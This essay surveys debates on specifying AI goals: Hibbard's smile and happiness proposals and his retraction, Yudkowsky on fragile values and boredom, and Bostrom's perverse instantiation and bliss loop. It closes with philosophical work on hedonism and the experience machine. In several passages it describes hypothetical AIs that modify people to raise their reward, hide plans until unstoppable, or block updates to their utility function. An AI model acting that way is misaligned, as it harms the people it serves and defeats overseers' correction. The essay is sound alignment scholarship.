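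His main argument is based on counting and doesn't depend on the story. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept divides all of these images into positive and negative examples, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. An enormous number of these concepts fit any realistic set of training examples. If the examples include human smiles, frowns, cats and boats but no molecular smileys, "human smile" and "human smile or molecular smiley" fit equally well. The machine's way of generalising determines which one it learns.

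Hibbard (2006) had already answered this in his third message to Yudkowsky. He argued that people constantly rely on agreeing with one another about classifications, and that they hardly disagree about what a human is. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it learned classifications by being rewarded for agreeing with them. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that "classify in the same way humans do" was a better wording for his first condition.

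Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard settled the matter. Yudkowsky showed that training examples don't force a machine to learn the intended concept, but he didn't show that it would learn one that includes molecular smileys. Whether greater understanding would prevent such failures became a much wider dispute. Hibbard's answer gives the machine more information about what people mean, but it then rewards the machine for agreement, which a machine can also produce. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines the machine mass-producing things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

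Yudkowsky also supposes, for the sake of argument, that the machine learns exactly the concept of a human smile that Hibbard had in mind. It would then take a person's face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies. Of his replies to Hibbard, this comes closest to literal freezing, though the machine fixes an expression in place, whatever the person feels. Like Powell's objection, it assumes that the machine recognizes its target correctly.

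### The admission of 2012

Hibbard was still confident in the spring of 2012. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he told Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence was intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser asked about a machine that filled the universe with tiny minds in endless pleasure. Hibbard answered that neither reasonable people nor a machine with an accurate model of their values would value such a history.

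In September he published a one-page retraction, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard 2012). He acknowledged that the machine would maximise its reward "by modifying humans" so that it could satisfy them more easily. He wrote that his publications of 2001, 2004 and 2008 all contained the error, so it affected life satisfaction as much as smiles. He credited the general point to Marcus Hutter, who had discussed in 2005 how a machine rewarded by humans might manipulate or threaten them, and Daniel Dewey, who had argued in 2011 that reinforcement learners may alter their surroundings to get more reward whether or not this achieves anyone's goals.

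Hibbard still called the smiley-face claim mistaken, and added that his admission of the true error made it moot. His position is consistent. The smiley-face machine has to misclassify something else as human happiness, but the machine in the retraction can classify everything correctly, because the people it has modified really are people and really are satisfied. His standard defence of the previous decade, that a superintelligence would recognise happiness at least as well as we do, therefore doesn't address the problem in the retraction.

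The concession covers more than Powell's objection. Powell's machine activates a part of the brain that people already have. A machine that can modify people could also leave them active and sociable but make them so easy to please that a dull job and the same conversation every evening deeply satisfied them. They would then meet every item on Hibbard's list.

By then Hibbard had a replacement, which he presented in a paper at a conference that year. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's list of his own writings, the Singularity Institute gave the paper its prize for the best work on the safety of general AI. He became a research associate at the institute in December.

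### Letting today's people judge the future

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives the fullest account of the new design, which starts with a *model-based utility function* meant to keep a machine from wireheading itself. The agent first learns a model of the world from its history of actions and observations, preferring simple models that make that history likely. It then calculates utility from the modeled state of the world.

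Hibbard tests this with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent feed itself any observations it chooses. In his example, the agent scores 1 whenever its action matches a hidden variable. It can predict the variable correctly in 99% of steps by watching the world, but with the box on it can only guess and is right half the time, so it leaves the box off. The result depends on the world being partly random, because in a fully predictable world an agent with an accurate model wouldn't need to keep watching.

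People are part of the world that the model describes, though, and the machine can still change them.

Hibbard splits the machine in two so that it can learn about people safely. The first part observes and builds the model but never acts on the world. It learns from the conversations of many separate assistants, each of which talks to just one person. The second part acts, and takes its utility function from the finished model. The machine learns people's values by questioning the simulated people inside its model, because Hibbard thinks real people can't write their values down accurately.

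In the first version of the calculation, the machine evaluates a possible future by running the model forward to it, having each simulated person rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, and averaging the ratings. Hibbard points out that this version has the old flaw, because the machine could get high ratings by altering the people who give them.

His remedy is to separate the people who judge from the lives they judge. The machine runs two copies of the model, one stopped at the present and one at the possible future. It shows each simulated person from the present an interactive picture of the future, lets them explore it, and asks for a rating. The utility function now has three arguments:

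*u*(*h*ₘ, *h*ₓ, *h*′).

Here *h*ₘ is the history from which the machine learned its model, *h*ₓ is the history up to the judges' time, and *h*′ is the possible future history that they judge. Because the model is uncertain, one *h*′ may fit several detailed courses of events. The machine averages all the judges' ratings for each course of events, then averages the results across the courses of events, weighted by their probability. Hibbard sets *h*ₓ equal to *h*ₘ so that the judges are people as they were when the acting machine started, rather than future people.

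To use invented numbers, suppose people today would rate an ordinary life 0.6 and a life of permanent stimulation 0.1, while people under stimulation would rate their own lives 1. If the machine uses the ratings of future people, it chooses stimulation, which scores 1 against 0.6 for ordinary life. It chooses ordinary life if it uses the ratings of people today, because stimulation then scores only 0.1. The machine can't raise that 0.1 by modifying anyone, because the rating comes from people as they were before it could act.

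This repairs the error Hibbard admitted in 2012. People whom the machine hasn't altered would have to approve of Powell's pleasure centres, the "satisfaction centers" and the contented people with dull jobs. Scoring the future by present standards also answers the question that continuous relearning left open.

The repair works only as well as the model predicts people's reactions. Hardly anyone has thought about most of the futures a very capable machine could bring about, so it would have to predict how people would react to things that appear nowhere in its training history. Yudkowsky's classification problem therefore recurs in the simulated judges. The acting machine also supplies the software that shows these judges the future, and they can't rate anything the software leaves out. Hibbard accepts that any learned model is approximate, and that a utility function calculated from it will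 be too.

The machine must also combine the judges' ratings. Hibbard compares the scale from 0 to 1 to the principle of one person, one vote, but concedes there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's values. If the judges never change, the values of one generation govern all later ones. He discusses replacing the judges with later people as humanity evolves, which his formula allows, but the machine would already have had a chance to influence those people. Updating the utility function creates another problem, because the machine may score higher by its current function if it prevents the next update. To deal with this, Hibbard proposes a more elaborate design in which the machine also models itself.

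An unvarying life might still be rated highly. In Hibbard's notation each judge rates a person's whole history, but in the procedure he describes the judge explores only a short interval at its end. A judge would presumably give a low rating to a wired-up body in a bed and a high one to a cheerful dinner among friends. Unless the judge happened to find a diary or a calendar while exploring, they could not know that the same dinner had taken place every evening for a thousand years. The machine then adds up the ratings of successive moments, with a discount for later ones, and Hibbard recommends keeping that discount small.

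## The endless repetition of one pleasant experience: Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Helm, Bostrom

Even if Hibbard's judges knew that the same dinner had taken place every evening for a thousand years, they would object only if they cared about repetition itself. Between 2009 and 2014, Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described futures in which a machine plays one pleasant experience forever, but they gave different explanations of what had gone wrong.

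### A mind without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind finds one highly optimised experience and replays it throughout all the space it can reach until the end of time. It doesn't mistake dolls for people, and it values much more than pleasure.

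The example supports Yudkowsky's much broader claim that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He says a full defence would require most of what he had written on his blog, and he doesn't attempt one in the essay. Instead he illustrates what he means by "fragile", which is that there is more than one human value whose loss alone would make the future worthless.

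He gives two other examples. One mind might value people's feelings but not what the feelings are about, so it would feel it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Another might value everything people value except experience itself, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He is less sure that the second is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

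Yudkowsky expected readers to reply that a superintelligence would notice that the replay was pointless and rewrite its utility function. But as he had told Hibbard, a machine has nothing separate from its code that could object.

### Which repetitions are boring

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), published earlier that month, tries to specify what boredom involves. A rule against doing the same thing needs a definition of "same". Changing the colour of the pixels slightly each time someone replays a level of a video game doesn't make it a new game. The two background tunes in the worked model got around the repetition penalty through the same kind of trivial variation. But a definition can also be too broad and penalise repetition that people don't mind, such as breathing in the same way for decades or living under the same laws of physics.

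He proposes that people should seek novelty at a middle level, in activities such as games, conversations and discoveries. Breathing and cell division are below this level, because they have so few variations that nobody could avoid repeating them, and other activities depend on them. Reasoning is above it, because it stays the same while the things people reason about vary enormously. A physicist would not make her life richer by getting bored of learning from evidence and believing whatever she read on an internet forum instead. An activity at the middle level is new, roughly, if it can still teach a person something they haven't learned before.

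Yudkowsky illustrates the levels with a conscious chess computer. It enjoys every game because the opponents and positions are always new. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program run, and sees the same code evaluate a position, sort the possible moves and look one move further ahead, over and over. Its games are as varied as before, but it could now describe its whole life as one repeated act.

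By this standard, a thousand years of dinners at the same table could be good if the conversation kept teaching people something new. If it didn't, the dinners would be as repetitive as the game. The standard is history-dependent, since what an evening can teach someone depends on what they already know. A designer would have to count what people have ever learned instead of what they remember, or the machine could erase their memories each night and make the same conversation instructive again. Yudkowsky offers the rule as an approximate account of how boredom should work in the long run, and he doesn't think the present human emotion works quite like this.

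### Whether a capable machine would get bored anyway

An obvious objection is that any capable agent would acquire boredom because boredom is useful. One commenter on *Value is Fragile* argued that a creature of roughly human intelligence that keeps doing the same thing is probably stuck in a local optimum, an option that is better than similar ones but not the best available. An agent has to explore to reach its goals, so it would need something like boredom as a method, even if its designers had left boredom out of its values.

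Yudkowsky agrees that agents must divide their effort between exploring and exploiting what they have already found. Evolution may have given people boredom for that reason, but people now want novelty for its own sake. An agent that explores only to find better options will explore less as it finds fewer of them. His example is a machine whose goal is as many paperclips as possible. At first it puts a lot of resources into looking for better ways to make them. As the returns diminish, it spends less time thinking and more time making paperclips, always by the best method it knows.

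A small calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly exploration can dwindle. Suppose a machine gives someone one experience per step. An untried experience is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 10, and the best one so far scores *b*. Trying something new gives 5 on average, so it costs *b* − 5 compared with repeating the best. It turns out better with probability (10 − *b*)/10, and the average improvement is then (10 − *b*)/2, which the machine can enjoy at each of the *R* steps that remain. Trying something new is therefore worthwhile when

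*R* × (10 − *b*)²/20 > *b* − 5.

If the best experience so far scores 9, the machine keeps exploring only if it has more than 80 steps left. At 9.9 it needs more than 9,800 steps, and at 9.99 more than 998,000. A machine with a million steps left will therefore explore until it finds an experience that scores about 9.99 or more, then repeat it for the remaining steps. The search takes about 1,000 attempts on average, or 0.1% of its time. With a trillion steps, it spends about a millionth of its time exploring.

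This result depends on the score having a maximum. Suppose instead that there is no maximum, the average is still 5, and each additional 5 units makes an experience about 2.7 times rarer. The machine then explores for about 9% of a million steps, or about 4% of a trillion. The share of time it spends exploring still shrinks, as Yudkowsky says, but far more slowly.

Both versions assume that the best option stays the best, which may not be true if the machine has rivals. One commenter on *Value is Fragile* thought that Yudkowsky's argument fully applied only to an AI that became powerful very suddenly. Another wrote that an agent can relentlessly optimise one function only if it gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Competitors would keep changing the conditions, so a machine that stopped exploring would fall behind, an objection that diminishing returns don't answer.

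Even so, the objection offers little protection to people in a machine's care, because the machine can explore for them. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, while AIs without consciousness search for a better one. A machine could keep inventing new computers and defences against its rivals while the people it looked after relived one afternoon, and their repetition wouldn't make it less competitive. If the machine develops boredom because boredom is useful, this affects its methods but needn't affect anyone's life.

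### People who like repetition

Other readers doubted that people want as much novelty as Yudkowsky claimed. In the first comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, someone whom others address as Robin wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they get money, status and sex. According to Robin, if these people want a new car every year, they want it for the status and don't expect to learn anything from it. Another commenter pointed to people who have played the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times and still enjoy it.

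Someone replied to Robin that these people's lives probably do change enough from year to year to teach them something, and that they would find a life anywhere near as static as a repeated video game unbearable. This seems right, since racing thousands of times against different opponents isn't the same as replaying one race. But Robin's objection still suggests that people need different amounts of variety, so a designer who wrote Yudkowsky's taste for learning into a machine might impose it on people who would rather go bowling.

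Another comment pointed out that interest in old pleasures recovers. Strawberries every six months may never be as good as the first time, but they needn't keep getting worse. If so, a machine with enough pleasures could keep people from getting bored by rotating them in a long cycle. A different commenter suggested that the mistake might be to assign a utility to "eat strawberries" at all, rather than to the whole sequence of which fruit someone ate on which day. That would replace a sum of momentary utilities with a utility that depends on the person's history.

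Some people would accept the loop. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that various friends of his endorse repeating optimal experiences without getting bored, although he admits that his social circles are strange. Whether they are right depends on what makes a life good, which philosophers have long disputed. Carlsmith is more interested in the implication that, if a future without boredom is worthless, as Yudkowsky argues, then putting these friends in charge of the future would be as bad as putting a paperclip maximiser in charge.

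### How wrong a goal has to be

According to Carlsmith, the broad lesson people tend to take from Yudkowsky is that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong utility function leads to worthless or horrible outcomes. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. In familiar situations, the right function and the slightly wrong one mostly agree. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger space of possibilities, where the two may no longer agree at all. In that case, a top score on the wrong function is no evidence of a good score on the right one, and the future the optimiser picks is likely to be about as valuable as a random arrangement of matter.

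Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two functions diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways of being slightly wrong.

On one meaning of "slightly wrong", the argument fails. Let *U* be the true value of a future and *V* the machine's score, and suppose they never differ by more than ε for any possible future. If the machine picks *x* and the best future was *y*, then

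*U*(*x*) ≥ *V*(*x*) − ε ≥ *V*(*y*) − ε ≥ *U*(*y*) − 2ε.

The machine loses at most 2ε, however powerful it is. *On the fragility of values* makes a similar point about a machine that maximises the true function plus a small stray term. It concludes that values are fragile when someone is first trying to define them, but fairly robust once they are fully spelled out.

Leaving out boredom is a large error by this test. If Yudkowsky is right about the endless loop, the omission raises the loop's score from almost nothing to the maximum. But it hardly affects the ranking of lives that people have actually lived, because nobody has lived the same minute a billion times, so a designer who checked the function against ordinary lives would find it nearly perfect.

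How values combine also matters. Suppose a future can have from 0 to 10 units of pleasantness and from 0 to 10 units of variety. If its worth is the product of the two, a machine that ignores variety may produce a future worth 10 × 0 = 0. If its worth is the sum, the same future scores 10 out of a possible 20, a serious but not total loss. A commenter on *Value is Fragile* made a related point by comparing values to the beams supporting a tower. Removing one of four large beams would be devastating, but only because each matters so much, and a tower on 25 smaller beams would suffer less from losing one. Yudkowsky's claim that a single missing value can ruin everything is true only if values combine in a way closer to multiplication than addition.

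Carlsmith then applies the fragility argument to people. If small differences in values are enough to ruin a future, two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure would each regard the other's ideal universe as worthless. Someone who read a book and changed a little might become a danger to everything their earlier self cared about. Carlsmith thinks the futures a great many humans would create would be much better than paperclips. The problem would go away if people's values converged after enough reflection, but he calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without some account of which differences matter, the fragility argument implies that almost anyone's values would ruin the future. The case against the endless loop doesn't depend on this general argument, because we know which value the loop lacks.

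### The literal-minded genie

Yudkowsky starts with human values and removes one. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, instead ask what would happen if something enforced philosophers' moral theories everywhere.

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that says it will return in fifty years. By then, you must give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it. Told to polish a dish, for example, the golem polishes it until it is as thin as paper. The genie has "superpower", so it can use methods nobody expected, and "literalness", so it follows precise rules without common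 sense.

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine giving a genie the goal of hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. The genie fills the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. They think a sufficiently powerful AI with the same goal might do the same. They take people's horror at this future as evidence that pleasure isn't the only thing we value, though a committed hedonist could reject that intuition and keep the theory.

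It isn't clear that literalness matters much in this example. If small minds can feel as much pleasure as large ones for less energy, then the theory recommends small minds, and a genie with excellent common sense would reach the same conclusion if it believed the theory. Literalness matters more once someone has to define pleasure for a machine. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a definition from neuroscience, in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to a sensation. A machine could then apply the maximum gloss to everything people sense, or restructure their brains so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying still on the ground, gets it. If the definition covers any reward signal, including those in a computer, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds that each set their own signal to the highest number they can.

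They then try another theory, on which what matters is that people actually get what they want, not just that they believe they have. By this theory, the machine could still do better by rewiring everyone to want to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia. People's present desires are often inconsistent, so no world can satisfy them all. One person's desire may also conflict with another's, whereas everyone can lie on the ground at once.

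Satisfying desires therefore fails in the same way as producing pleasure, because in both cases the machine changes people until they are easy to please. Hibbard admitted to this error in the same year. Muehlhauser and Helm still recommend further work on ideal preference theories, a family of desire-based views.

In a note, they say they have in mind a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs", and they contrast a machine that has one with a reinforcement learner, which might wirehead itself. This doesn't commit them to rating each moment separately, because a state of affairs can take a long time, as when someone has visited every continent. For the idea of such a function they cite 2012 work by Hibbard, who defined utility functions over whole histories that same year.

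### From smiles to the bliss loop

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who wrote the goal. The idea is very old. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), an online reading-group guide to the book, mentions genies, King Midas and the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. A commenter there adds that genies in stories often twist a wish to teach the wisher a lesson. Bostrom's AI has no such motive and only looks for whatever meets its goal most fully.

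Bostrom's first example of a goal is "Make us smile". The AI paralyses people's facial muscles to keep them smiling constantly. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The programmers might then specify the feeling itself instead of its outward signs, with the goal "Make us happy". Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that they can define happiness for a computer. The AI then implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

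Bostrom's next example, the bliss loop, follows from a slightly different goal, to maximise our pleasure. He considers electrodes relatively inefficient for this. An AI would more plausibly copy people's minds onto a computer, give them the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy, and repeat the recording forever on fast hardware. A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) conflates the two outcomes, describing electrodes that keep people's brains on a permanent bliss loop. In the book, the electrodes stimulate living people, while the loop replaces them with recordings.

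Bostrom adds that the loop counts as giving *us* pleasure only if the digital minds count as us. The AI must also value every repeat of the recording as much as the first playing. If it does, a computer that runs the recording a thousand times faster than real time produces a thousand minutes of bliss every minute. If the AI counts each distinct experience only once, the recording is worth one minute of bliss however often it plays.

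Bostrom says that the AI may well understand that nobody meant this, but that its goal is to make people happy, and what the programmers meant matters to it only as a means to that goal. Some critics deny that such a system is plausible. In a related example, an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy behaves well while it is weak, like Hibbard's machine in Yudkowsky's criticism. Once it can implant electrodes, it stops behaving well, or hides its plan until nobody can stop it.

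Asking an AI for less than the maximum might not help. Bostrom considers an AI that only has to make a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps counting and checking them, and builds more computers to help. The same reasoning applies to an AI that only has to keep everyone reasonably happy. It would keep looking for ways to reduce the chance that someone falls short, and a person held in one fixed condition is easier to predict than one who might fall in love or change jobs. The AI could then prefer to freeze people because doing so is reliable, even if it is no more pleasant for them than ordinary life.

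A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought programmers could solve the problem with a simple addition, by telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The commenter argued that any perverse way of doing this would break the last condition, and that if the AI can't understand that condition, there is no reason to think it understands "make ten paperclips" either. This is a fair reply to the idea that every goal must have a disastrous reading. It is less useful when the goal is happiness, because an AI that makes people much happier has to change how the world goes on. The programmers would have to say which changes they wanted, so they would again have to specify a good life.

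### Which of these depend on rating moments separately

Yudkowsky blames a missing value, Muehlhauser and Helm blame an inadequate theory of what is good, and Bostrom blames a method that the programmers didn't foresee. All three explanations can be true of one machine, since programmers might adopt hedonism, which leaves out boredom, and then fail to foresee recordings. But the explanations suggest different fixes, and a utility function that penalises repetition would help much more in some of these cases than in others.

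| Outcome | What would change if repeats counted for little |
|---|---|
| One experience replayed by a mind without boredom (Yudkowsky) | The mind would seek varied experiences, and its other values would still apply |
| Tiny minds looping one pleasure (Muehlhauser and Helm) | The pleasures would vary, but the minds would still be tiny |
| People rewired to want to lie on the ground (Muehlhauser and Helm) | They might want a series of trivial things instead of one |
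| Permanent smiles (Bostrom) | The machine might vary the smiles it forces on people |
| Electrodes in the pleasure centres (Bostrom) | The stimulation might vary |
| A one-minute bliss loop (Bostrom) | The recording would be longer, or the machine would keep making new ones |

The loops depend on scoring each playing of the experience without regard to earlier ones, but each playing can still be scored as a whole rather than instant by instant. The mind in Yudkowsky's example might value love affairs that develop over years and discoveries that build on one another, and the single experience it replays might then be an entire lifetime. Its score would be history-dependent within each lifetime but would ignore whether the same lifetime had happened before.

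A machine could keep people lying on the ground even if it didn't score each moment separately. Some desires, such as the desire to raise a child or finish a novel, are about a long stretch of time, and a machine that satisfies them has to take account of the whole stretch. But if it can change what people want, it can give them the desire to lie undisturbed for a thousand years. That desire is also about a long stretch of time, and the machine satisfies it by keeping them still.

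Bostrom's method also applies to goals designed to prevent repetition. If the goal is for people to remember varied lives, the easiest way to achieve it may be to give them false memories. If the goal is for their lives to actually be varied, false memories won't satisfy it, but the machine can still choose whatever kind of variety is easiest to produce. Bostrom says similar problems would arise for a programmer who cared about justice, freedom or human rights instead of happiness.

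## Whether an unchanging pleasant life is a bad one: the oyster, the experience machine and the hedonist reply

Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Helm, and Bostrom all expect their readers to be horrified by an endless pleasant loop, but a hedonist might not be. Hedonism about well-being is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person, and pain the only thing bad in itself. If hedonism is true, someone held in great pleasure forever may have an excellent life. Philosophers were arguing about such lives long before anyone worried about machines, and their usual example was an oyster.

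### The oyster

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would accept a life of the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would. Socrates then considers what that life would be like without a mind. Without knowledge or true opinion, Protarchus would not know he was enjoying himself. Without memory, he could not recall past enjoyment, and without the power to calculate, he could not anticipate future enjoyment. Socrates says this would be the life of an oyster, not of a man.

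This oyster's pleasures are as great as ever, so it resembles a person who relives one ecstatic minute and forgets it each time. But a hedonist can reply that feeling a pleasure is different from knowing that you feel it. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, borrows Daniel Haybron's example of someone who has stopped noticing a refrigerator's whine. When it stops, they realise it had been making them miserable. If people can have an unpleasant experience without knowing it, they can presumably have a pleasant one too. Socrates's objection also doesn't apply to an unvarying life in which people keep their memories and their ability to reason.

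In *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a magnificent life of a million years with an "oyster-like" one that had very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. He expected some moralists to find this repugnant, but he didn't think they were justified.

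Roger Crisp turned the comparison into a choice in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), in a passage reprinted on BLTC Research's page *Haydn and the Oyster*. You are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be popular and cheerful, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as you like.

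Suppose Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year, or 77,000 over his 77 years, and the oyster gets 0.001 a year. The oyster draws level after 77 million years. If its pleasure is a thousand times fainter, it needs 77 billion. In general, if pleasures simply add up, a constant pleasure of ε a year overtakes a finite life worth *V* after *V*/ε years, however large *V* is and however small ε is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures mainly by their intensity and duration, so on his view a long enough oyster life must be the better choice. Many people say they would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length, though some would choose the oyster's. Frozen bliss would need much less time than the oyster's life to outweigh an ordinary human life. At the worked model's rates of 6 for ordinary life and 9 for bliss, a little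 over 51 years of bliss equals 77 ordinary years.

Discounting would keep the oyster's total from overtaking Haydn's. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, the oyster's whole life is worth 0.1 units, however long it lasts, while Haydn's is still worth about 54,000. But Haydn's life comes out ahead only because almost everything after the first few centuries is given almost no weight. If he had lived for a million years, the later symphonies he might have written would hardly count either.

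John Stuart Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare, for instance, is by its nature worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. Taken literally, this view violates the continuity condition that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on preferences. On this view, Haydn's life ranks first, a million years as an oyster second, and one year as an oyster last. If Haydn's pleasures outweigh any amount of the oyster's, even a one-in-a-billion chance of them is worth more than the million years, so no gamble between Haydn's life and the single oyster year is exactly as good as the million years. No ordinary utility function can represent this ranking. The ranking also doesn't rule out freezing people, because a machine could hold everyone in the pleasure of reading the same sonnet.

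### Whether a good life is a sum of good moments

The oyster's life comes out as better because the comparison adds up the value of each life's moments. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the value of a life is not this sum. He imagines one life that climbs from a deprived childhood through setbacks to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that slides from a blissful childhood and early triumphs into disaster and a miserable old age. The moments of the two lives can have the same values in a different order, such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8, 6, 4, 2, which both add up to 20. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the rising life to be better.

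Velleman doesn't insist on that judgement. His argument only requires that it be reasonable, because an additive theory rules it out from the start. An additive theory also implies that a happy childhood adds value to a life that no later disaster can take away. Velleman says we don't read biographies that way. After the opening chapters we may know how well someone's first fifteen years went, but we don't think those years have limited how well or badly the whole life could turn out.

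A machine rewarded for rising happiness could use electrodes and turn up the current slightly every year. Velleman's explanation of his example suggests why this wouldn't be enough for a good life. He thinks an event matters to a life partly through its meaning, which depends on how it relates to other events. A politician offered ten years of success might not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, but he would care whether they rewarded his earlier efforts. Winning an election after years of toil would make the toil worthwhile. If he won the lottery and retired instead, he might be just as well off from day to day, but the toil would have been unnecessary.

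Like the lottery win, the operation in the worked model makes people happier in a way that has nothing to do with anything they were trying to achieve. Afterwards nothing happens that could redeem an earlier misfortune or complete an earlier project. Velleman's view corresponds to a demanding kind of history-dependent utility, in which the value of an event can depend on why it happened as well as when.

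Other philosophers disagree with Velleman. A later book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the story of a life should count only when it affects the person's experience. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) defends the view that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) finds the preference for lives that improve over time plausible but asks what could explain it. Someone who believes that only moments matter could still accept some of Velleman's judgements by saying that a moment is better when it rewards earlier effort. The value of a life would still be the sum of its moments, but the value of each moment could depend on what came before, much like adding a diary to the machine's state.

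### Boredom in an endless life

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that an endless life could stay worth living. In a 1973 essay on the tedium of immortality, he discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who took an elixir and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a person like her has already happened. She is bored and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again.

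Williams thought the rest of us would eventually face a similar problem. If our characters stayed the same, we would run out of things that could engage us. If they changed enough to keep us interested, it isn't clear why we should want to live on as the people we would become. Pereira and Timmerman, in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, call the philosophers who follow him "immortality curmudgeons". These philosophers argue that at best we have no self-interested reason to live forever, and at worst an immortal life would necessarily be bad for us.

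This counts against frozen pleasure only if people can still get bored. Boredom is unpleasant, so a machine that maximises happiness would remove it, and Yudkowsky's imagined mind never had it. But Williams also thought that a person might fail to be bored because they weren't noticing or reflecting enough. On that view, removing people's boredom would only stop them from noticing what their lives lacked. A hedonist would reply that a life lacks nothing if it never feels as if it does.

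### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known challenge to that answer. The machine can give you any experience you want. You would feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. If they are right to refuse, something must matter to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

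Life in the machine can be varied. A user could ask for a troubled youth, gradual improvement and a peaceful retirement, like Velleman's rising life. Refusing the machine is therefore evidence that people care about reality, but little evidence of whether they mind repetition. An unvarying life among real friends is repetitive, but the bliss loop is also unreal.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 people, and only 16% said they would plug in. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused gave irrelevant reasons that rejected part of the scenario, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction.

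People may also have been reluctant to leave the lives they already had. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the choice. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine and could now leave. When their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine, and when they would be a millionaire in Monaco, 50% did. De Brigard attributes such answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for how things already are. The encyclopedia's figure of only 13% choosing reality matches the prison version, where people had an obvious reason to stay. The Monaco result is better evidence of the bias, because half of the students said they would give up a very pleasant real life for a simulated one they were used to.

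Reversing the choice doesn't remove the bias but makes it favour the machine. Weijers tried to avoid this by asking 82 people about a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had been in the machine. Boris would not remember choosing between the machine and reality, and participants had to ignore the effects of his choice on his family and friends. This time 54.5% said the machine would be best for him.

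Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's machine offered far more pleasure than reality, so someone might value reality and still think so much extra pleasure outweighed it. Rowland therefore gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Only eight chose the machine, and seven of those had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

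| Scenario | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside, real life in prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, real life as a millionaire (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine (Weijers) | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |

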